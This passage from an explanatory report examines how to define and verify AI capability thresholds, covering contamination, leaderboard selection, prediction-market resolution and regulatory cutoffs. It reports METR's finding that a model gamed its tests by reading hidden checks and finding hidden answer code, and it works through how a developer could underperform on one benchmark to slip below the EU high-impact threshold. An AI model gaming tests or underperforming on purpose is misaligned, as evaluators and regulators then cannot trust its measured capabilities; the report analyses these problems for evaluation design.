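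An author can't test GPT-3 on new questions, but can still use them to check whether a candidate's old scores are misleading. Suppose the candidate and two models with public training data all score about 72% on TriviaQA. The author writes 500 similar trivia questions, and the two other models get 68% and 70% right, while the candidate gets 45%. The new questions can't be much harder, since the other models did almost as well as before. Luck can't explain the candidate's shortfall either, because it is about eight times the standard error of the difference. The author can conclude that the candidate's TriviaQA score is misleading without knowing how the candidate got it.

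The main drawback is the work of writing several hundred good questions. Keeping them secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes like those in FrontierMath. Closed models run on their developers' servers, so the first test gives the developer the questions. A set of new questions can therefore test each closed model only about once.

### Publishing the best of 27

A developer can raise its score by testing several models and publishing only the best result, without changing how it trains them. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings.

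In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests, with 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the Arena let some developers test unreleased models privately and choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4 in 2025, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and no academic laboratory tested any.

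Choosing the best of several scores raises the reported score even if the models are equally good. Researchers demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. When they entered two different variants of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the ratings of the two identical copies have overlapping confidence intervals and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. It also rejects a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by about 100 points, arguing that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. Their paper is also inconsistent about the result, giving a gain of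 about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6% of contests instead of 50%. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena is defending its own site and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

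A developer who can choose among scores benefits from luck, so LMArena doesn't answer the objection by saying, correctly, that the identical copies differed only by luck. Suppose the standard error of a rating is 10 points, roughly what it was in the experiment. The highest rating among 27 identical models will then be about 20 points too high on average. A model whose true rating is 15 points below a threshold has a 7% chance of reaching it in one test. If the developer enters 27 copies, there is an 85% chance that at least one will reach it.

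More votes on the chosen model remove this advantage. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, LMArena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. LMArena still shares the results of private tests only with the developer, so the policy does not address an objection from the AI blogger Simon Willison, who had argued that hiding the other variants' scores encourages developers to game the site and withholds useful information about how well they are doing.

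### Registration and independent runs

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants at a time, for example three. A capability criterion could similarly require registration. Before a test, whoever proposes a candidate publishes its exact version, the test conditions and the date, and the first result counts even if it is bad. Registration takes almost no effort, but requiring it excludes scores that a developer published earlier without registering. If those scores are needed, they could be accepted provisionally until someone repeats the test.

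Registration works poorly with public tests, because a developer can run them in private as often as it likes and register only the variant that did best. Having someone else repeat the test doesn't fully solve this. On the Arena, a repeat collects new votes, so a variant's earlier luck doesn't carry over. But on a fixed test, a variant that happened to suit those 500 questions will suit them again. The gain from choosing the best variant is usually smaller on a fixed test, since variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, but removing it requires new questions.

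Independent runs still catch wrong test conditions, arithmetic mistakes and scores from a version that nobody can obtain. Singh and colleagues warn that the version of a model on the Arena's public leaderboard isn't guaranteed to match the one that developers sell. A volunteer can cheaply run an open model of about GPT-3's ability on half a dozen tests.

An outside test of a closed model may not be fully independent. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before METR published it in June. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on secret information. METR also warns readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. Anyone setting a criterion that requires an "independent" run should therefore specify whether a run under such an agreement qualifies.

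### Sounding like ChatGPT

Two well-known claims to have matched OpenAI's models relied on judges who compared replies. One was *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which trained LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for less than $600 in total. Five of the researchers compared the two models' replies without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. *Alpaca* describes the models' performance as very similar but acknowledges that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. With 179 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for Alpaca's share of wins runs from about 43% to 58%, so the result isn't strong evidence that the models were tied.

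Later that month, the Vicuna Team (2023) announced a 13-billion-parameter chatbot with "90%* ChatGPT Quality". They had trained it on about 70,000 conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that people had shared online. GPT-4 scored both chatbots' replies to 80 questions, giving each reply up to 10 points. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. In a note marked by the asterisk, the team called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

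The 92% overstates how close Vicuna came to ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's reply as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions. The scoring also gave weak models high totals. LLaMA-13B, the model Vicuna started from, got 74% of Vicuna's total in a direct comparison, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's reply on more than 90% of the questions. And a model's score depended on which model it was compared with. Vicuna's total for the same 80 questions was 638 when GPT-4 saw its replies next to ChatGPT's and 704 when it saw them next to Alpaca's.

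In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained similar models and had about 70 paid raters compare the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's replies to be equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with known answers, the models did no better than before the training and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

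The imitation models had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation and 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation answered a technical question with a confident introduction, a tidy list and a summary, and almost everything in it was wrong. The volunteers were not experts and had little time, so they often missed such errors. GPT-4's ratings as a judge followed the same trends, so it missed them too.

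These results show that a preference vote is poor evidence of knowledge, but they don't show that small models can never match large ones. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger model helped a great deal, and they thought that a far larger and more varied set of imitation data might also help. Small models have since improved, and one trader on Manifold's small-model market bets on "yes" partly because training on the output of large reasoning models seems to work well.

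A criterion that uses votes should therefore add tests with known answers, which takes little work because such tests already exist. Some qualities, such as how well a story reads, have no answer key. Those need judges who know the subject and have time to check each reply, and 255 prompts would then take experts days instead of hours. A quick look at a few replies is enough to catch a model that gives the same reply to every prompt, but it won't expose a good imitation of style.

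### A model that cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's test that METR couldn't say how capable it was. The test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model obtained information about the hidden checks that would judge its work. In another, it found hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same software.

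The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the test can measure |

GPT-5.6 Sol fails a criterion of "a time horizon of at least 24 hours" in the first row and passes it in the other two. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the upper end of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

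Other agent tests have similar loopholes, such as giving credit for an empty result or leaving solutions in a project's history. Tests like those in the GPT-3 paper have fewer loopholes, because a model that only receives and returns text can't search the computer for the answers.

A criterion that involves agents should include a rule on cheating, written before the test. METR's existing rule counts cheating as failure, so its standard method gives 11.3 hours. That rule is sensible for a forecasting question, since a candidate should have to demonstrate the capability honestly. The rule should also specify who decides what counts as cheating, because METR found that its result depended heavily on which cheating attempts it detected. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The drawback of such a rule is that somebody has to read long records of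 what the model did, and people may disagree about a clever shortcut that the task never explicitly forbade.

Counting cheating as failure could be dangerous in a safety rule because it may understate what a model can do. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Without such evidence, a developer should close the loophole the model used and run the task again, or assume the model can do it.

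### Gaming and ordinary optimisation

A single rule against "gaming" would require someone to judge intent, which is often unclear or absent. A developer who trains on CodeAlpaca may not know that it contains test questions. Nothing in METR's report suggests that OpenAI wanted its model to cheat.

Some developers also train for a test on purpose without doing anything wrong, much as a student works through practice papers. Gudibande and colleagues trained one of their models on 6,000 invented questions in the style of Natural Questions, with answers from ChatGPT. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, which closed most of the gap to ChatGPT's 31%. Singh and colleagues found that adding data from the Arena to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that the gain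 may not carry over to votes by people, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model as its judge.

A threshold should take account of how broadly an improvement applies. Training on reworded test questions probably helps little with new questions of the same kind. Practising on similar questions does help with new ones, but practising trivia won't make a model better at programming. A more capable model will usually do better on both new questions and other kinds of task. New questions therefore expose gains from training on reworded test questions, and a varied list of tests limits the benefit of practising one kind of question. Using varied tests makes the evaluation longer and more expensive, but nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

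Some cases fall between practice and contamination. For example, one GSM8K question is about the combined age of Emil's father and brother, and a training question has the same structure with different names and numbers. Yang and colleagues leave open whether that counts as contamination. Allowing it seems reasonable for "at least GPT-3 level", because the candidate still has to do the new calculation. Anyone who disagrees should say so in the criterion, since many developers routinely train on such questions.

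## Deciding whether a threshold has been met

### The X that stayed blank

The Manifold market *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required a model to outperform the November 2023 version of GPT-4 "in at least X standardized major benchmarks". The market's author wrote "Will specify later" beside the X but never specified a number. AI researchers also had to agree that the model was better, and the model's codebase had to be freely available.

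The traders' comments were mostly about the words "open source". Meta called its Llama models open source, but one trader pointed out that Simon Willison would insist they were only "open weights". Another wondered whether the market was just a bet on how somebody would answer the question. The author had stopped replying, so nobody could settle the point or supply the X. In May 2025 the market resolved N/A, which on Manifold cancels the bets.

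Any criterion can turn out to be incomplete, so it should state who decides and how. That person can follow the wording strictly, rely on an outside measurement, use their own judgement or ask a panel.

### Following the wording

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post from January 2026, collects cases from Kalshi and Polymarket, two real-money betting sites, in which people lost bets on technicalities. One Kalshi market was about how many people had watched the 2025 Oscars, and it was to resolve when a major news source published the figure. A few minutes after the ceremony, the *New York Times* published a preliminary number without labelling it as preliminary, and the next day it published a higher one. Kalshi used the first article, so traders who had bet on the correct number lost.

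A Polymarket market on whether the US would invade Venezuela defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". On 3 January 2026, US forces bombed the country and captured its president, and the US government announced that it would run Venezuela. Polymarket resolved the market to no, because the US didn't seem to be trying to control territory. Many people would call this an invasion, but the definition was public, so traders could at least have seen the risk that the market would resolve differently.

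### Relying on an outside measurement

A criterion can name a source, such as a leaderboard, whose figure decides whether the threshold has been met. The people who run the source usually have no stake in the bet, but the source can be wrong on the day the bet is resolved. Polymarket used maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a well-regarded research group, for a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before the deadline, someone changed the map to falsely show the town in Russian hands. Polymarket resolved the market to yes, and the change then disappeared from the map. The institute said the change was unapproved and dismissed a staff member.

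AI scores can change too, as five figures in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra did. A simple protection is to count a score only if it still stands two weeks later. This wait would probably have caught both the false map and the preliminary Oscars figure. The criterion also needs a second source in case the first has no usable number. METR, for example, did not consider any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

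### The author's judgement

The AI researcher Leo Gao wrote a Manifold prediction market that specified when he would use his own judgement. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* was about whether the best language model would still be a transformer. It would resolve to no only if the best model differed from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. If test scores didn't show which model was best but one was obviously better overall, Gao would decide for himself. If he found it too close to call, the market would resolve to yes, because no other design would have clearly surpassed transformers.

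People can still disagree about what counts as close, and traders asked Gao about several specific designs. But a close call resolves to a known result rather than N/A. The market stood at 97% on 14 December 2025, shortly before it closed.

A question's author can also specify in advance how it will resolve if nobody runs the test. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* was about whether an AI system would make better predictions than Metaculus's users. If no one ran the test, the market would resolve to the author's own estimate of the probability that an existing AI could have done so, given four months of one engineer's time. If the estimate were 70%, each "yes" share would pay 70% of its full value. The author promised not to bet in the market.

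Other forecasting questions rely on the spirit of the question to settle unclear cases. Manifold's *Will a language model comparable to GPT-4 be trained* is about whether someone will train such a model by 2028 with about a tenth of the energy that GPT-4 needed. The market stood at 92% in a copy from 12 July 2025. Under its rules, it will be resolved "in its spirit", to avoid arguments over whether a model used a tenth or a ninth of the energy. The rules also accept a model that is within roughly a factor of ten of the threshold. Read literally, that would include a model that used as much energy as GPT-4, but resolving the market in its spirit protects traders from this badly written rule.

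The word "comparable" is undefined in that market, but this matters little when a candidate is far past the threshold. In the comments on a related Manifold market, a trader argued that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, already qualified. The trader estimated that training GPT-4 used 50 to 60 million kilowatt-hours, so the threshold was at least 5 million. Training DeepSeek V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. At 0.35 kilowatts per chip, that is just under 1 million kilowatt-hours, which the trader doubled to allow for other equipment. Even if each chip drew twice as much power, the total would be about 3.9 million. The trader also thought DeepSeek V3 was much better than the original GPT-4, so no plausible reading of "comparable" would exclude it.

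The creator of that market had deleted their account, so the trader had to ask Manifold's moderators for a decision. A criterion that relies on its author's judgement should therefore name someone else to decide if the author is unavailable.

Authors who promise to follow the spirit of their criteria sometimes reserve the right to rewrite them. Manifold's *AGI When?* described its criteria as "still in draft form" while people were already trading. Rewriting lets an author fix mistakes, but it can also change the bet for people who have already traded. Clarifying only the cases that the criteria leave open is fairer.

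### Asking a panel

Parallel, the group behind one of the question-writing guides, proposed an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a pool of volunteers with technical knowledge of AI who would resolve difficult questions for any forecasting project. In one of its examples, someone predicts in 2000 that by 2020 a program will play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The necessary methods very probably existed by 2020, but nobody had tried to build the program, so on a strict reading the prediction was wrong. The council could instead judge whether such a program would almost certainly have succeeded if someone had tried.

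The council was also meant to compare results across benchmarks and to decide what vague technical terms cover. Both would help with a GPT-3 criterion if a strong candidate had not been run on some of the listed tests. Parallel planned to keep a database of verdicts, which would help authors predict how the council would rule on a new case.

Whoever picks the panel can influence the result. In Metaculus' older question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), disputes go to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. An author with a firm opinion needs only one of the two to agree. A Manifold copy of a later, harder AGI question can resolve "yes" in any of three ways, whichever comes first. One is a decision by a similar committee, and another is a "confident credible statement by its developers". A company eager to announce AGI could therefore settle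 the question before any committee meets.

Three judges who are each right 80% of the time, independently, reach the right verdict by majority vote about 90% of the time. In practice they gain less, because they all read the same unclear text and tend to make the same mistakes.

Polymarket has a much larger panel, made up of owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote on disputed markets. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their UMA to the winners, so each voter tries to vote with the majority. That usually means voting for the truth, since it is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. Astral Codex Ten describes a clear case where this failed. Traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal pushed for a "yes" while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee recommended "no" two minutes before voting ended, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then changed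 its recommendation to match the vote, which ended at 99% for "yes".

Panels have trouble with words people use loosely, even when the facts are clear. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that most news organisations at first refused to call a suit, though some later did. The voters deciding the bet changed sides several times before settling on no. "GPT-3 level" is at least as loose as "suit", so a panel needs scores to judge whether a system has reached it.

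### The case for rules and the case for judgement

Fixed rules let people work out in advance what will count. They leave less room for bias from an author who has money or friends on one side, and someone else can apply them after the author has left. But as Astral Codex Ten puts it, "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand", however much effort prediction market platforms put into their rules. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so a few are bound to depend on something nobody thought of.

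Judgement handles surprises better, but traders then have to predict the judge as well as the event. Judgement also works badly near the threshold, where a decision is most likely to be needed and reasonable people are most likely to disagree.

Fixed rules should decide nearly everything for "at least GPT-3 level", because most of the evidence is numerical. A judge can decide the few remaining matters, such as whether a developer added code for one particular test or whether a run followed the stated test conditions. The criterion can list these matters, name a judge who doesn't bet, and state, as Gao does, what happens if the judge can't decide.

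### Catching ambiguity beforehand

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) measures how well careful checking works. At FutureSearch, the researchers had AI agents with web access turn news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 forecasting questions. Other agents then rated each question on its quality, its ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, about 11% of the original number.

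An experienced forecaster resolved a random 100 of these questions by hand and found that three should be annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the true rate at 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. Their estimate is above 3% because their method adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the sample, which gives 4/102. The rate for Metaculus, about 8%, is just inside that interval, so the evidence that the automated system does better is fairly weak.

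All three questions failed because data were missing, not because a word was vague. A US government shutdown stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the required figures. A capability criterion could fail in the same way if it names a leaderboard that never tests the candidate. Before naming a source, an author should check that it already publishes the required kind of figure for that kind of system.

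Human reviewers may be too suspicious. Outside experts reviewed 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (8.1%) as so ambiguous or flawed that they were unlikely to resolve successfully. In the hand-checked sample, only 3% needed annulment, although with such small samples the difference could be due to chance.

These results probably overstate how well the method would check AI capability questions. The questions behind them covered at most three months, and most were about government policy, economics, courts and diplomacy. A criterion that stays open for five years leaves far more time for a benchmark to be retired or a new kind of system to appear.

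Bosse and colleagues also used AI models as judges. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. On the 100 hand-checked questions, this panel gave two wrong answers and missed two of the three annulments. Similar judges, human or AI, can all miss the same problem. Across all 1,499 questions, the Gemini copies alone would have annulled none. One question was about whether a US agency would list certain grants on its website during a set period. Gemini looked only at the current page, while Opus either found archived copies from the period or recognised that it couldn't verify the answer.

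### "Weakly general AI"

Even a well-specified criterion can mislead people who see only its title. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is probably the best-known example. It requires one unified system to pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily complete. An older version of the text on Metaculus had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title.

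| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by exchanging messages | Reliably pass the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots |
| Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | At least 90% on a robust version such as WinoGrande |
| Mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam | Do as well as the 75th percentile of students, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
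| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s | Learn to explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play |

In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that only the Atari game was left. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system to do all of these, so results from three different systems don't meet it, even if each claim is right.

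The individual claims are also open to dispute. The evidence is strongest for the Turing test. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* describes an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. That figure applies only to trials in which the researchers told the model to adopt a human-like persona. Judges at past Loebner contests asked chatbots Winograd questions, so a strict reader could demand a test with tougher questioning.

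The Winograd claim is doubtful for GPT-3, because the much stronger GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, below the required 90%. The claim can only hold for an easier version of the test. Newer models have probably passed 90%. The SAT rule is hard to check because developers seldom publish their training data, and a model trained on much of the public internet has probably broken the rule by seeing more than ten SAT exams. A strict judge could therefore reject almost every leading model, however good its mathematics.

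The requirement to learn an old Atari game may keep the question open for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI is, because somebody has to let a general system learn the game within the time limit and publish the result. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about testing an OpenAI agent on games, describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and kept open only by this requirement.

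The forecasters are predicting when one system will pass these four tests and somebody will announce it, although people quote the forecast as the date when AGI will arrive. The game or the SAT rule could delay that date until long after a system meets most people's idea of weak AGI. The date could also come before a system can do most kinds of work, since nothing on the list requires doing a job. The rule that one system must pass all four tests makes that less likely, because a system that can do four such different things can probably do many others.

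When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI on 18 October 2025. By 30 October 2025 their median was 17 October 2027, and Metaculus' list of AGI questions for 26 July 2026 gives 23 August 2028. Some of this shift of almost three years may reflect closer attention to the question's detailed criteria rather than slower expected progress in AI.

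The Manifold market added the condition that "industry experts" agree. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system rule. Another refused to bet, saying the experts would be biased.

Metaculus' harder question about a "general AI system" may have a similar problem. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves to yes if a system settles the Metaculus question but the market's creator would not call it AGI. The market stood at 76%, although only seven people had traded. Any of these forecasts is safer to quote with its tests, for example "forecasters expect one system to pass these four tests by 2028".

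### The price of "GPT-3.5 level"

Stanford University's annual AI Index report tracks how quickly the price of using a model at "GPT-3.5 level" has fallen. It defines that level by a single score on the MMLU exam, so it tracks the price of using a model that gets that score, but many readers will take it to be the price of replacing GPT-3.5.

The two prices can differ a great deal. Suppose GPT-3.5 cost $10 for some amount of text, the cheapest model with the same MMLU score now costs $0.10, and the cheapest model that also matches GPT-3.5 at writing and programming costs $0.50. The price has then fallen 100-fold if only MMLU counts, but 20-fold if writing and programming count too. Contamination can also make the price seem to have fallen further than it has, because a small, cheap model can reach the MMLU score by training on reworded questions, as Llama 2 13B did.

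A single score is still a reasonable choice for a long price series, since anyone can look it up for hundreds of models. Prices have almost certainly fallen, but the size of the fall depends on how the threshold is defined, so anyone who repeats the figure should mention that it is based on MMLU.

### Matching the most advanced models

The EU AI Act uses a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations as a shortcut for its underlying criterion, which is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Unlike GPT-3, this reference point changes whenever a developer releases a better model.

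The definition doesn't say how many models count as the most advanced, so if one model led on every test, a strict reader could count only that model, while a generous reader could include the best twenty. The EU AI Act partly solves this by letting the European Commission decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. *Article 51* also requires the Commission to update the computing threshold when technology changes.

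Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a way to measure "match or exceed". The study was written for the Commission's research centre and does not represent the Commission's position. It uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. With four benchmarks and more than 30 models, the method gave these weights:

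| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH level 5, the hardest part of the MATH test | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

To get a model's overall score, an evaluator writes each of the four results as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25. A regulator would choose a borderline model and use its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

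A model that gets 72% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-Diamond, 55% on MATH level 5 and 90% on HumanEval has a total score of about 1.30 and counts as high-impact. Most developers want high scores, but a developer who wants to avoid regulation has a reason to do badly. GPQA-Diamond has the largest weight, so losing points there lowers the total most. A drop from 50% to 40% on GPQA-Diamond reduces this model's total to about 0.98, just below the threshold.

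Under the proposed shortcut, developers would save money by testing a model on MMLU-Pro first and stopping if it scored below 65%. This makes evasion even easier, because a developer would only need its model to underperform on one test. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the damage to a developer's reputation to discourage this. They also want a ban on training models to do worse on the tests, and a rule that the regulator's result replaces the developer's if the regulator gets a substantially higher score with the same method. The last measure seems the most useful of the three, because it doesn't require proof of intent.

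They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Their full list already shows the need for updates, since it includes SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. But as the threshold rises, an unchanged model can drop out of the high-impact group.

Whether a threshold should move as models improve depends on its purpose. A moving reference keeps a regulator's attention on the newest models, whose risks people understand least. Relaxing controls on an old model can also make sense once many others offer an attacker the same help, because restricting that one model then achieves less. But a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. A rule about a specific danger should therefore use a fixed threshold, which regulators should loosen only when there is evidence that the danger has shrunk. Forecasting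 questions usually need a fixed reference too, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the candidate improved or the target moved.

### Who decides for AI developers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put three companies' cyber thresholds side by side.

| Company and framework | What triggers the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold; an earlier version called the capability potentially serious but left the threshold undecided |
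| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Without human help, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out novel attacks from only a high-level goal |

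Google DeepMind's threshold is based on the harm that results, compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's are based on what the model can do, with no such comparison. A model that can automate attacks could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level but stay below Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if few criminals had access to it.

Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common measure for misuse. For each type of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average harm of a success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

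Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a publicly available model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to $240 million, and AI accounts for $140 million of it. The harm due to AI is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for access through a public service, usually less for access limited to trusted customers, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download. With a factor of 0.3 for trusted customers, the harm due to AI falls to $42 million.

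The measure puts differently worded thresholds on one scale, but nobody knows the inputs well. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 total only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their own attack numbers, success rates and release factors as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. At present the method is more useful for showing what two companies disagree about than for deciding whether a model has met a threshold.

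AI companies often use internal tests that outsiders can't inspect to judge whether their models have met a threshold. The same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and announces the result, in which it has a commercial interest. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, would object if someone wrote and resolved a question while holding a large bet on it. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outside auditors can check and that companies could make stricter but not looser. Enforcing them would require an oversight body with the power to inspect companies and impose consequences.

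One proposal for AI systems that automate AI research is to watch the speed of progress, which avoids guessing at the harm they might cause. An auditor would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its normal trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. But the trend is another moving reference. If progress speeds up a little every year and the auditor keeps recalculating the trend from recent models, every model may look normal. Fixing the years that define the normal trend would prevent this.

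## A worked specification of "at least GPT-3 level"

Two existing targets have an exact number, a fixed test and public scoring rules. One is from MLPerf, a set of speed contests for AI hardware. The other is from nanochat, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models cheaply.

### MLPerf's loss target

One MLPerf contest measured how quickly a computer could train a network of GPT-3's size to a target quality. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* gives the target as a log perplexity of 2.69 on C4, a large collection of web text. This is equivalent to a perplexity of e<sup>2.69</sup>, or about 14.7.

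Contestants trained the network for only a small part of the usual time. David Kanter, who runs MLCommons, told AIwire (2023) that the organisers first trained the network on part of C4 and saved a copy, which contestants then trained on another 1.3 billion tokens. Slides from Kisaco Research put this at 0.4% of GPT-3's full training and the test text at 11.5 million tokens. Full training could have taken weeks and cost millions of dollars, according to IEEE Spectrum.

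The benchmark results are easy to mistake for the time needed to train GPT-3 in full. Salvator announced in *Acing the Test* that 10,752 Nvidia chips had finished the benchmark in 3.9 minutes. At the same speed, training on all 300 billion of GPT-3's tokens would have taken 15 to 20 hours.

As a capability criterion, the target would admit any program that predicts C4 well enough, even if its ability to answer questions had never been tested. It would exclude chat models that return text without probabilities. Loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so models that divide it differently would need a different target, and 2.69 can't be compared with the loss of 2.078 that MosaicML's scaling law predicted for GPT-3.

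A falling loss may reveal little about ability, as a later MLPerf contest shows. According to MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training*, the organisers started from a Meta model already trained so well that it had nothing new to learn from C4. They therefore replaced its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with one with a vocabulary of 32,000 instead of 128,000. This gave the model something to learn, but much of it was probably how to handle the new tokens.

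### nanochat's "GPT-2 grade"

In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy set out to train a model as good as GPT-2 for under $100. The target was a CORE score above 0.256525, the score of the largest GPT-2 model. CORE is a chance-corrected average over 22 tests (see the guide *core metric*). OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000, and Karpathy beat the GPT-2 score in January 2026 for about $73.

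This target is closer to what people mean by "level", because a model has to answer questions on many subjects. But it leaves no margin for variation between training runs. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists the CORE scores of seven runs that used the same command. They range from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and four of the seven beat GPT-2. The average is 0.0006 above the target, which is less than a third of the average's standard error, and it would be below the target without the best run. A single run would therefore have had little better than even odds of reaching "GPT-2 grade".

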